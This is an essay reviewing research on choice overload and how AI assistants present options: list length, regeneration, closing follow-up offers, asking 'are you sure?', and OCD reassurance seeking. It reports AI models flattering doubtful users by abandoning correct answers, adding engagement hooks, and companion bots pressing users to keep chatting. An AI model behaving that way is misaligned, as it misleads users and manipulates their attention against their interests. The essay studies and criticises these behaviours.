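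*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with 5,036 people in total. On average, people did about as well with the longer lists, which averaged 34 options, as with the shorter ones, which averaged about 7. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% range from 0.09 in favour of longer lists to 0.12 against them.

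Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the jam study with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket, and found no overload. His doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, reports three such replications with 850 people in total, none of which found overload.

An average near zero could mean that the number of options hardly matters, or that long lists help some people and harm others. The experiments' results varied more than chance would produce. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, which is a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, a long list would cause overload of at least 0.2 standard deviations in about 30% of settings and a benefit of at least that size in about 25%. Those shares may be too high, because a few experiments with very large effects in both directions accounted for most of the variation.

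### When overload appears

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when people are unsure what they want, the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, or people mainly want to save effort. After allowing for these four conditions, they found a statistically significant overload effect.

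Chernev's earlier experiments show how much the first condition can matter. In one, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those with no ideal chocolate in mind showed overload of 0.72 standard deviations, while those who had one did better with 16 chocolates, by 0.36 standard deviations. All three of Chernev's experiments of this kind found overload in one group and a benefit in the other. Averaging all six groups gives overload of only about 0.13 standard deviations, which doesn't describe any of them well.

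Options are easier to compare when one is clearly the best, because the number of others then hardly matters. Time pressure and the amount of detail both affect how difficult the task is. In an experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, people chose from 6 or 30 pencils. The longer list did no harm when the pencils differed in one respect, but it caused overload of 0.81 standard deviations when they differed in six. Another experiment found overload of 1.21 among people who had to choose chocolates quickly and almost none among people who didn't. Both chocolate figures are very rough because each condition had only 21 people.

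Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, distinguish between two goals, browsing and buying. Someone who is only browsing gains less from a long list because she won't buy anything, but she also has no decision to worry about.

Zhang and Xu also explain how both meta-analyses can be right. They argue that satisfaction rises and then falls as a list gets longer, and that the peak comes at different lengths for different people and situations. Nearly all the experiments compared just two lengths, so their results depended on where the peak was.

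For example, suppose that Ruth's satisfaction with a list of *n* sofas is

ln(n) − n/p

where ln(n), the natural logarithm of n, is the benefit of having more to choose from. It grows more slowly as the list gets longer. The other term, n/p, is the effort of comparing the sofas, which grows by the same amount with each one. Satisfaction is then highest when the list has exactly *p* sofas. An experimenter who compared lists of 6 and 24 would get these results:

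| Length at which satisfaction peaks (p) | Satisfaction with 6 | Satisfaction with 24 | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.78 | Overload |
| 13 | 1.33 | 1.33 | No difference |
| 30 | 1.59 | 2.38 | More is better |

All three people would be overloaded by a long enough list, but the experiment would detect this in only one of them. Someone whose satisfaction peaks at 13 sofas would prefer 13 to either 6 or 24, but the experimenter would conclude that list length made no difference to her.

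Scheibehenne and colleagues are right that the number of options predicts very little by itself, but Chernev and colleagues can also be right that it matters a lot in some conditions. Zhang and Xu argue, from mathematics and simulations, that the published experiments would be unlikely to have such mixed results unless overload were real.

It is clearer that the effect of having more options varies than what it depends on. Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed that people who know what they want benefit from more options. But in his thesis, Scheibehenne tested several other proposed conditions in six laboratory experiments with 595 people, and could rule out most of them as explanations. Effects in published experiments were also about 0.27 standard deviations further towards overload than those in unpublished ones, so a review that relies on published work will tend to find more overload.

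### Two products in a message

Xiaoyang Long and colleagues studied a much larger experiment on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. People who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes received an automatic message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw a message during two months in 2020.

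Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases, and messages with three or four led to fewer of both. About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never started looking. The fall was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothes than for electronics or beauty products. Long and colleagues suggest that people expected to regret a wrong choice and didn't want to do the work of avoiding one.

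Two is far fewer than 24 jams, but the situation was different. These shoppers had already found something that interested them and could search the rest of the site at any time. The experiment tested how many products to put in a message nobody had asked for, so it is better evidence about the message Ruth received in the evening than about the list she requested.

The study also measured sales, which matter more to the seller than to the shopper. Someone who ignores a message about four lipsticks may be no worse off. With 1.6 million people, the researchers could detect differences far too small for any one shopper to notice.

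### Sixty recommendations from ChatGPT

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) argued in *Decisions with ChatGPT* that AI is different because people welcome very long lists from it. They ran five online experiments with American adults in February and March 2023. All participants read an imaginary scenario, and most saw a list of recommendations. Ratings were out of 7.

| Scenario | People | Number of options | Result, in the same order |
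|---|---|---|---|
| Asking ChatGPT for popular songs | 265 | 3, 10, 20 or 30 | Satisfaction with the list: 4.32, 4.45, 4.76, 4.86 |
| Asking ChatGPT for popular songs, and perhaps buying one | 315 | 3, 30 or 60 | Satisfaction with the list: 4.74, 4.97, 5.17. Intention to buy: 3.32, 3.46, 3.83 |
| Asking ChatGPT or a well-travelled friend what to see in Kyoto | 440 | 3, 20 or 70 | Intention to visit: 4.84, 5.05, 5.28 (ChatGPT); 5.64, 5.80, 5.24 (friend) |
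| Asking ChatGPT or a travel website what to see in Kyoto | 210 | 10 or 60 | Satisfaction with the list: 5.00, 4.96 (ChatGPT); 5.13, 4.04 (website) |
| Deciding whom to ask about Kyoto | 251 | Up to 5 or up to 50 wanted | Share choosing ChatGPT: 7%, 15% |

Ratings of ChatGPT's lists tended to rise slightly with length. Going from 3 songs to 60 raised satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, probably partly because people rated three as too few. When Kim and colleagues compared 60 places in Kyoto with 10, which is closer to the choice an assistant's designer faces, people liked ChatGPT's two lists equally. It is fairer to say that people didn't mind 60 recommendations from ChatGPT than that they preferred them.

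People who saw 60 songs may have thought that was too many. In the two song experiments, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the number of songs on a scale where 4 meant optimal and 7 meant too many. People who saw 10 songs averaged 4.25, and people who saw 60 averaged 5.41.

A bigger problem is that nobody in Kim and colleagues' experiments on list length had to choose a song or a place. People only rated the list or said how likely they were to act on it. Using imaginary scenarios isn't necessarily a flaw, since Scheibehenne and colleagues found similar results for real and hypothetical choices, but people in those hypothetical experiments still had to pick something. Shoppers found the 24 jams more attractive than the 6 until they had to decide which to buy. Similarly, people could like a list of 60 songs and still struggle to pick one.

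A long list also makes it easier to answer favourably. Someone who sees 70 places in Kyoto needs to like only a few to say she would visit, and she can go to several, whereas Ruth wants only one sofa.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people welcome long lists from ChatGPT because its recommendations are accurate and personal. But everyone who saw a list of a given length saw the same screenshot, so the recommendations weren't personal. ChatGPT's advantage over the travel website must have come from what people believed about it, which may have changed since early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

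ChatGPT also didn't do especially well against the friend. The friend's least popular list, which had 70 places, got almost the same rating as ChatGPT's most popular one. When people chose whom to ask, 188 of the 251 picked the friend and 28 picked ChatGPT, although the paper's summary describes a general preference for ChatGPT. More people picked ChatGPT when they wanted 50 suggestions, which is sensible, since few friends would write down that many.

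### Five songs and sixteen drones

In *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025) asked 56 younger adults, with an average age of 21, and 74 older adults, with an average age of 74, to pick one song for a road trip and another for a journey in a spacecraft. For each choice, participants first listed as many songs as they could remember in up to five minutes and picked one. They then chose again from five songs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggested based on their answers to a short survey about their musical tastes. They could listen to the songs and ask for more.

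Both age groups found it easier to choose with GPT-4o, especially for the spacecraft, but they were about as satisfied without it. Among older people, those with lower scores on a cognitive test found it harder to choose a road-trip song from memory, but not with GPT-4o's suggestions.

Everyone chose from memory first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Ishibashi and colleagues also didn't vary how many songs GPT-4o offered, so they can't tell whether fifty songs would have been worse than five. The results do show that a short, tailored list can spare people some effort without making them less happy with their choice.

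People who have to think of their own options seldom end up with too many. In a master's thesis, *Fast and Slow*, Cizza (2024) asked 198 people to list options for everyday situations, such as what to wear to a costume party. With no time limit, they listed five on average, and those who listed more were not clearly more or less satisfied with what they picked. Thinking of more options takes effort, so most people stop. An AI assistant removes that limit, so its designers have to decide how many options it should offer.

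A long list of options may affect people's satisfaction, and it may also lead them to choose badly. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) gave 156 students three design problems and asked them to pick the best drone for each from an AI-generated set of 2, 8 or 16, with a different set size for each problem. Xu and colleagues used performance figures from a flight simulator to determine which drone was best. The students picked it less often from 8 or 16 drones than from 2.

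Some of that fall is inevitable, because a student who guesses has a 50% chance of being right with 2 drones and about a 6% chance with 16. But guessing doesn't explain all of it. When students saw only performance figures, 155 picked the better of the 2 drones, while 66, or about 42%, picked the best of the 16.

The problems also differed in more than the number of drones. One student remarked that the odd-looking drone A "outperforms B in every metric", which suggests that the problem with 2 drones had an obvious answer. A long list should do little harm when one option is clearly best, so the students might have done nearly as well if they had compared the same drone with fifteen others it clearly beat. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't set out to test the number of options, and recommend that someone do so.

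A student who chooses from more drones may pick the best one less often and still end up with one that is at least as good. Suppose that the quality of drones follows a bell curve. On average, the better of 2 drones is then 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. A student who finds the best of 16 only 42% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, gets a drone that averages about 0.67 above the mean, which is slightly better than if she always found the better of 2. But she spends more time choosing and may be less confident in her choice.

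Of the 155 students who picked the better of the 2 drones from the numbers alone, 55 switched to the more conventional-looking one when they also saw pictures. The pictures may have misled them or shown practical problems that the simulator didn't account for.

Companies can also test shopping assistants on simulated customers, which are language models. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing simulated customers were at least as likely to accept a recommendation when there were too many options. The researchers added a component that makes acceptance less likely as the conditions for overload build up, and set its strength using Chernev and colleagues' results. Because the researchers built overload into their simulations, the simulations can't show that people who use AI get overloaded.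 But the results for existing simulated customers do show how a company could wrongly conclude that long lists are harmless if it tested them only on software that can easily compare sixty products.

### An assistant that knows Ruth's tastes

Suppose one assistant has helped Ruth furnish two flats and knows that she likes firm seats and dislikes velvet, while another knows only what she has just typed. Chernev and colleagues' four conditions suggest that she may not necessarily be able to handle a longer list from the first.

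The condition about uncertain preferences concerns what Ruth knows, and she may be unsure what she wants even if the assistant could predict it. The assistant would help more by telling her what it has noticed, for example that she has twice returned soft sofas, so she can decide whether firmness matters to her. The other assistant could help in a similar way by asking her a few questions before listing any options. If Ruth already has a particular sofa in mind, a long list from either assistant should do her little harm, because she can skip whatever doesn't match.

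An assistant that knew Ruth's tastes better could make her options harder to compare. Her first list had ten sofas, but only two would do, so she had just those two to compare after ruling out the rest. The better-informed assistant might have given her ten that would all do, with none clearly the best. She would probably find that list more attractive but take longer to choose from it.

This would matter less if the assistant used what it knew to shorten the list. If it can rank sofas well enough that Ruth's favourite is nearly always in its top three, she gains very little from seeing the other seven. An assistant that knows nothing about her taste can't safely shorten the list, because three sofas picked at random from sixty would have only a 5% chance of including her favourite. It therefore has the best reason to show her a long list, even though it can give her the least help in choosing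 from it.

The difficulty of choosing depends partly on how much the assistant writes about each sofa. Ten sofas with six details each give Ruth sixty facts to compare. An assistant that knows she has a dog and a narrow hallway could describe only the fabric and the width, which would leave her with twenty. The pencil experiment suggests that this could matter as much as shortening the list. But the assistant should still mention a serious fault, such as a weak frame, even if Ruth has never asked about frames.

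A shopper's goal can change from one day to the next, even if her tastes don't. On a train on Sunday she might enjoy scrolling through sixty sofas with no intention of buying any. If she is moving on Friday, she would probably rather see three. Even an assistant that knows her well could get this wrong, so the simplest solution is for her to say whether she wants many options or a few.

These are inferences from experiments on products such as chocolates and pencils. To test them, researchers could have an assistant give people lists of 3, 10, 30 or 60 products and ask them to choose one to keep. Half the people would get lists based on their own tastes, and the rest would get lists based on a stranger's. The assistant would tell everyone that it had made the list for them, since Kim and colleagues' results suggest that believing a list comes from a clever system may be enough to make people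 like it. The researchers would need at least three lengths to find a peak, and would have to ask people about the list and, some weeks later, about the product. They should also record who chose nothing, because those people would have no product to rate, and leaving them out would make the longest lists look better than they were.

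## What regenerating and being asked to reconsider do to AI users

Ruth saw her first ten sofas together, so she could compare them. She couldn't know what the next ten would be like, or that a message would arrive that evening. When options keep coming, a person has to judge what she has against things she hasn't seen. Psychologists have tested how this affects people choosing chocolate and wine, and there is now some evidence from people who use AI to write, make pictures and plan a night out.

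### Options that arrive one at a time

Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, had 87 people choose one of five gourmet chocolates. Some saw all five descriptions at once. The others clicked "next" to see them one by one but could still pick an earlier one, so both groups had the same information when they chose. Everyone tasted their chocolate and rated their satisfaction out of 7. The experimenters then entered them in a draw for a box of 25 of their chosen chocolate and let them switch to one of the other four or to an unknown one called Troubador.

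People who saw the chocolates one at a time were less satisfied than people who saw all five together (an average of 5.37 compared with 6.40), and fewer of them stuck with their choice for the box (26% compared with 75%). More than a third switched to the Troubador, although they knew only its name.

Mogilner and colleagues think the reason is hope. Someone who sees five chocolates together compares them with each other. Someone who sees one at a time compares it with a better one she imagines, and she may still be imagining it after she has chosen. If so, the effect should disappear when people are too busy to imagine anything. The experimenters therefore made some participants memorise a ten-digit number while choosing, and the two groups then came out about the same, with satisfaction of 5.85 and 6.05. (The figures in the last paragraph are for people who memorised only two digits.)

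In a second chocolate experiment, with 198 people, some participants first wrote about a time when they had felt hope. Among people who saw all five chocolates together, this lowered average satisfaction from 6.18 to 5.63, the same average as for people who saw them one at a time and had written about something neutral. The writing task gives better evidence for the explanation than asking people how hopeful they felt, because disliking a chocolate may make someone hope for a better one.

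The gap in satisfaction was about 1.0 standard deviations in the first experiment, with about 20 people per group, and about 0.4 in the second, with about 50 per group. The second figure is probably more accurate because the groups were larger.

In the third experiment, 129 people at Stanford's business school tasted four red wines and chose a bottle to take home. As the participants were leaving, the experimenters unexpectedly offered to swap the bottle for an unknown wine.

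| How people tasted the wines | Hope for a better option (out of 7) | Regret (out of 7) | Share who kept their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 3.60 | 2.02 | 84% |
| One at a time, able to go back | 5.07 | 2.02 | 65% |
| One at a time, unable to go back | 5.50 | 3.20 | 40% |

In the wine study, being able to go back to earlier options prevented the extra regret but not the extra hope. If that result carries over to AI assistants, keeping old answers, as Gemini does, would spare users some regret, but they would still wonder whether the next answer would be better.

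These experiments show that people were less satisfied with their choices in small matters of taste, but don't show that anyone chose badly. People picked much the same chocolates and wines regardless of how the options were presented. Mogilner and colleagues suggest testing whether hoping for a better option also lowers satisfaction when people choose practical things, which would include most of what Ruth asks an assistant for.

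A user whose assistant lists ten sofas is also closer to the group that saw everything together. Ruth, who gets one cover letter at a time and presses a button for another, is closer to the group that clicked "next". But the chocolates stopped at five, while Ruth can keep regenerating letters, so her hope for a better one could last longer. Her hope is also more reasonable, because pressing the button sometimes does produce a better letter.

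### How often people try again

Someone who regenerates an answer hopes the next one will be better. In *Next output is better?*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write of an "overgeneration effect" in people's use of generative AI. Under the search model, generating too much could mean regenerating when the likely improvement is worth less than the time it takes to read the result.

The improvement from regenerating shrinks quickly. Suppose the quality of Ruth's letters follows a bell curve, each regeneration gives her a new random draw from it, and she can tell which letter is best. A second letter then improves her best one by 0.56 standard deviations on average, a third by 0.28, and a tenth by only 0.05, though the tenth takes her just as long to read as the second.

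Typed requests that only repeat an earlier one are less common than the worry about regenerating might suggest. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Among messages after the first in each conversation, about 7% repeated a request without adding anything, and about 36% asked for another attempt with some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Most of the rest were new requests.

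In WildChat, for every message that only asked for another answer, between five and six gave ChatGPT information it could use. The gap may be smaller in practice, because WildChat records only typed messages, and people who want another answer can press a button instead. The conversations also date from 2024 or earlier, when first answers were worse and people had more reason to correct them.

Frequent revision doesn't mean that people are unhappy. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compares two ways of using a creative design tool, searching a gallery and chatting with an assistant. It reports that 44.4% of chat users reformulated their request, compared with 33.1% of gallery users. Gallery users reformulated because the search had missed what they wanted. Chat users had mostly seen a design and wanted to change it, for example to make it bluer. This second kind of revision has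 option value because people have learned something from the first version.

When each attempt costs money, people may stop for reasons other than being satisfied or deciding sensibly that they have done enough. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), people who made 3D environments with AI often stopped when they ran out of credits or time. One was confused that a single prompt had used 2,000 credits. Another saw no change after adding details to his prompt, so he wrote a new one from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. A limit on attempts would have protected someone who was generating aimlessly, but it could equally have stopped this man before he wrote the prompt that worked.

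Old versions also create work for users. *PromptMap* (2025) describes artists who often go back to earlier images, both to use them as starting points and to work out how the model behaves. The more images they have made, the harder it is to find the one they want.

In the simple model, a perfect searcher never goes back to an earlier letter, because they would have stopped at the first one that was good enough. So when Ruth generates five more letters and then uses the first, either she has learned from the others that the first was unusually good, or she regenerated too many times. A company that keeps old versions could count how often users go back, but it would have to ask them which explanation applies.

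### Satisfaction after repeated revision

The most worrying result about people choosing with AI comes from *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment in which participants looked for a live event to attend. Some could search only by chatting with an AI system. The experimenters asked participants how satisfied they were and measured how much they valued their chosen event in dollars, using a method that gives people a reason to state their true value.

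People who had only the chat valued their event less, searched for longer and were less satisfied with both the event and the search. Some kept asking for a particularly long time. This measured harm to AI users includes both the reduced liking and the lost time that the case against open decisions predicts.

But the experiment compared ways of searching, and chat differs from a page of listings in many respects. People may have both kept asking and disliked their events because the chat interface didn't let them see what else was on. To show that repeated asking itself causes the dissatisfaction, researchers would have to give everyone the same interface and vary how many times they could ask.

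Other studies found that people became happier as they revised. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), people wrote with one of several assistants and rated the interaction every three turns. One assistant, also called DiscoverLLM, was trained to help people discover what they want. Its users were satisfied early and stayed that way, while users of the other assistants started lower and became happier only after more back-and-forth. At the end, 84% of DiscoverLLM users rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% and 72% for the others.

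Revising seems to have helped people whose first draft was poor, but a better first draft would have helped them more and saved them time. The study didn't assign people to revise more or less, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the revisions. Some people could have become more content because they got used to the assistant.

*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025) describes about 600 sessions in which 20 people refined AI-generated images. They felt that the system understood them best around the third round, and they most often needed four rounds to get a satisfactory image. Anyone who was satisfied after two rounds had no reason to continue, so the later rounds probably contain a growing share of images that were going badly. That alone could explain why people felt less understood after the third round, so these results don't show that people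 should stop around then.

People also seem able to dislike an AI's drafts and still be content with the result. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants were almost always dissatisfied with what the AI wrote first. Most asked for another draft or adjusted the text, and many finished satisfied and feeling that they had written the text themselves, even when they had made only small edits. They reported this in their own words straight after the task. Their reports don't show how they would have felt if they had accepted the first draft, or how they felt a week later.

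An experiment could separate the effect of having more options from the effect of seeing them one at a time. Researchers would have an assistant write five cover letters for each person from the same request. One group would get only the first letter, another would see all five side by side, and a third would have to press a button for each new one. If the third group sent letters as good as the second group's but liked them less, the difference would come from how the letters were presented. If both groups sent better letters than the first group, the extra versions would also have helped.

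### Offers at the end of a reply

Follow-up suggestions differ from regeneration because the user hasn't asked for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant*, which announced a model released in March 2026, includes a sample reply that calculates how far an arrow could fly. The reply then offers a "much more interesting" calculation that includes air resistance, and asks for the distance, the type of bow and whether the scenario is realistic. Someone who needed a rough figure already has one, but the offer would help anyone who needed to know where the arrow would land, because air resistance cuts the range by more than half.

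Some researchers consider too many such offers manipulative. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists "interaction padding", which includes wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions, among the dark patterns of language models. Dark patterns are designs that steer people towards what suits the company. But a question that is padding for one user can help another.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine faults, including the "engagement hook", a tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. The best model overall, Grok-4.7, committed 13.8% of the faults it was tested for, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

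Those figures combine hooks with faults such as flattery and failing to admit to being an AI, so a model could have a low rate and still end every reply with an offer. Huang and colleagues also chose messages likely to bring out the faults, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. They point out that a violation is behaviour that earlier work links to risk, and doesn't mean a user was harmed.

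Direct evidence of harm from these offers is mostly complaints. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that users found ChatGPT's teasers annoying before OpenAI cut them back, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. A teacher wrote in *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that GPT-5.6 kept suggesting next steps outside the lesson plan despite instructions not to. A TechRadar writer felt that leaving ChatGPT's questions unanswered was like ignoring a friend's text.

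The last complaint suggests that an offer can make people worse off even when they ignore it. But these accounts come from people annoyed enough to write, so they are weak evidence of how many others feel that way. None describes someone becoming less happy with a decision.

The clearest benefits appear among people who didn't yet know what they wanted. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared two assistants for people browsing for content, one that started the conversation and one that waited for the user. People explored 7.4 categories on average with the first and 4.1 with the second. Both groups felt about equally in control, but each had only 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control. Exploring more categories also doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice.

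Users of a study assistant in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026) praised it for suggesting follow-up questions they would otherwise have had to think up. One compared it to a "curiosity engine" and said that the more they used it, the more they wanted to keep chatting. This may be good for a student, who always has more to learn, but bad for someone who has just bought a sofa and has no choice left to make.

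It can be hard to separate help from pressure in companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended every reply with another question. One man told his companion that he felt low, answered its questions and felt better. It then pressed him to describe feeling better, when he might otherwise have stopped chatting.

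The harm from Ruth's evening message is therefore an inference. People in Van de Calseyde's experiments expected to feel more regret when they had doubted a decision after making it, and an offer to compare newer models could start such a doubt. The studies of follow-up questions looked at people who were still exploring, learning or talking. An offer that helps Ruth in the morning, before she orders, might not help her that night, after she has ordered.

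### Asking the assistant whether it is sure

Users can also ask the assistant to reconsider. Suppose Ruth asks which day a museum is closed, is told Tuesday, and types "are you sure?" She has given the assistant no new information. If it changes its answer to Monday, it may have found a mistake, or it may be giving way because she sounded doubtful. Researchers call going along with the user sycophancy, and Huang and colleagues include it, under the name "deference", among the nine faults they list.

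Whether asking helps depends on how often the assistant gives up right answers as well as how often it corrects wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *a* the share of wrong answers it corrects when asked, and *b* the share of right answers it abandons. Asking improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × a > p × b

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the user asks whether it is sure, it corrects 10 of its 20 wrong answers but changes 16 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, so it ends up with 74 right.

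Ruth sees only that the answer has changed. In this example the assistant changes 26 answers, 16 of which were right, so she would do better to keep the first answer. When the assistant stands by its answer, it is right in 64 of 74 cases (about 86%), so she can be slightly more confident than before she asked it to reconsider.

Asking an assistant to reconsider improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers more often than it abandons right ones. An assistant that is right 80% of the time must therefore be more than four times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to abandon a given right one, and one that is right 95% of the time must be more than nineteen times as likely. So asking a very good assistant whether it is sure can do more harm than asking a mediocre one, unless the better assistant is also better at telling when it is wrong.

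Unlike the students who gained by changing exam answers they doubted, Ruth may ask the assistant to reconsider every answer. *Why 'Thinking More' Isn't Always Making Generative AI Smarter*, from the University of Maryland, reports that telling a chatbot to try again or think harder can make its answers worse. That research is about models that reason for too long, which is a different fault from giving in to a doubtful user, but in both cases Ruth can't assume that a second attempt is better.

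A more specific question can help her more. If she asks where the assistant got the closing day, it can look for the museum's own timetable, and she can check it. The question is then useful because it brings in new evidence, as she did when she said the first ten sofas were too deep for her hallway.

Such a check isn't possible for matters of taste. If Ruth asks whether the grey sofa was the right choice, the assistant can write a good case for grey and an equally good one for green. A sycophantic assistant would probably notice her doubt and argue for green. If she had sounded pleased, it might have praised the grey one. Either way she would learn very little about the sofas, and if it argued for green, she might become less happy with the one she has.

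### People who keep needing reassurance

For some people, asking again is part of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. These acts include washing and checking, and asking for reassurance can work the same way.

Suppose Tom has OCD and is afraid that he left the gas on. He tells an assistant what he remembers, and it says the stove is almost certainly off. He feels better for a few minutes, then wonders whether he described it properly and asks again. Because asking brings relief, he learns to deal with the fear that way and is more likely to ask next time. He also never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer.

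This is why exposure and response prevention, a standard psychological treatment for OCD, has people face what they fear without doing the thing that relieves the fear. Therapists often also ask relatives to stop giving reassurance, usually as part of a plan agreed with the patient. Tom's sister might learn to tell him that she knows he is worried but won't answer.

An assistant could make Tom's problem worse in several ways. His sister eventually goes to bed, but the assistant will answer for as long as he asks. Regenerating an answer could also make things worse because the wording varies by chance. If one answer says that a leak is "very unlikely" and the next says that it is "unlikely", Tom may spend an hour wondering why "very" is missing. A closing offer of a checklist for making sure the stove is off would be thoughtful for most people, but it could give Tom a new ritual.

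This is an inference from how clinicians understand and treat OCD, and it concerns a minority of users. Most people who ask twice have an ordinary reason, such as a vague first answer or an important decision. Somebody with a new medical symptom may need to ask several questions before knowing whether to see a doctor. Even Tom could benefit from one clear answer about how to recognise a gas leak, since he might otherwise spend the night reading frightening stories online.

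Answers that settle nothing are therefore a better sign that someone is in trouble than a large number of questions. A person who asks about a sofa's price, then its width, then its fabric is making progress, while Tom returns to the same fear without any new information.

Researchers could measure the harm by studying people already in treatment for OCD who use a chatbot for reassurance. With their therapists' agreement, a randomly chosen half would first work on giving up the chatbot reassurance, while the rest would start with a different compulsion. If the first group's symptoms improved faster over the next month, using the chatbot this way was probably sustaining the illness more than the other compulsions were.

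### What companies could measure

Companies that run assistants hold records of millions of decisions, but the records mostly leave out what users did next. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which someone asked an AI system for help with a purchase. In 49 of them, the person sent no further message about it. They may have bought the first product suggested, bought something else or given up, and a company that saw only the conversation couldn't tell which.

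Abandonment rates can also mislead by counting some successes as failures. The creative tool recorded a 59.5% abandonment rate in chat, but *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* explains that this was too high because users who left the chat and then exported their design showed up in a different session.

Long conversations are just as hard to interpret. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a chatbot sometimes gave visitors a stored copy of an earlier answer instead of a new one. The copies scored about 24 percentage points lower in users' votes, but visitors whose first answer was a copy were about as likely as other visitors to ask a second question. Fewer than one in ten visitors asked a second question, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that a company can't judge how much people liked an answer by whether they continued the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025)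 notes that people may also write more because they are angry, for example to complain to a chatbot that won't let them leave.

A company could get much better evidence by randomly removing the closing offers, and changing nothing else, for half the users who had just said they had made a decision. Two weeks later, it could ask both groups what they had chosen, whether they had changed it and how content they were with it. The survey could also include a question from *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which asked people how a chatbot's response had affected their intention to follow through with their original decision.

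Even a small effect on satisfaction could matter across so many users. The company would need about 6,300 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If one user in fifty replied, it would have to ask about 630,000 people, which is feasible for the companies that run the largest assistants but for hardly any university.

The company would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the assistant. If the offers drove away those who disliked them most, a survey of the remaining users would make the offers look harmless. The company would also need to ask how well what people chose was working, because some who reopened a decision would have been right to. If the offers made a thousand people slightly less pleased with their sofas and led ten to return sofas that hurt their backs, the company couldn't judge from the average satisfaction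 score alone whether to keep making the offers.

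## When an assistant should help someone settle

The same offer to revisit a decision can help some users and harm others. People who hold the third position therefore want an assistant to help someone settle when she has little left to learn and a mistake would do little harm, and to help her keep looking when one more fact could change an important choice. The assistant would need an effective way to help people settle and a way to judge when to use it.

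### Closing the menu

*Turning the Page* (Gu, Botti and Faro, 2013) tested whether small physical acts can help people settle. Gu, Botti and Faro argued that people who have chosen from a long list tend to keep comparing what they took with what they gave up, and that covering or putting away the rejected options gives them a sense of choice closure. Gu's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Choice Closure on Satisfaction* (2013), gives full figures for the paper's four experiments and for an earlier one.

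In the tea experiment, students opened a menu of 24 teas, read the descriptions and picked one. Some then closed the menu and others left it open before the experimenter took it away. Everyone drank the same tea, whatever they had picked. Among students who had nothing else to do while drinking, those who had closed the menu were more satisfied.

The table shows the main comparison from each experiment, with satisfaction out of 7. The last column is calculated from Gu's averages and standard deviations.

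| What people did after choosing | People in the whole experiment | Satisfaction with the act | Satisfaction without it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned their back on 24 chocolates | 96 | 4.13 | 3.17 | 0.60 |
| Put a transparent lid over 24 chocolates | 142 | 6.03 | 4.78 | 1.03 |
| Closed a menu of 24 teas | 148 | 5.43 | 4.64 | 0.67 |
| Closed a menu of 24 biscuits | 154 | 6.33 | 5.33 | 0.90 |
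| Put a transparent lid over 24 biscuits | 146 | 6.19 | 4.90 | 0.98 |

These acts made no reliable difference when people chose from only six chocolates. Closing the biscuit menu made no difference when the experimenter did it (5.67 compared with 5.62) or when students closed it only so that she could read a chart on the back. Putting the lid on before choosing didn't reliably help either.

Gu proposes that closure makes people more satisfied because it stops them comparing. Students who covered the 24 chocolates reported comparing less, but this accounted for only about 0.19 of their 1.25-point gain in satisfaction. The tea experiment gives better evidence, because the experimenters told some students to recall the teas they had rejected and others to concentrate on the taste of their own. The first group was less satisfied (4.48 compared with 5.14), though recalling teas may also have been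 duller.

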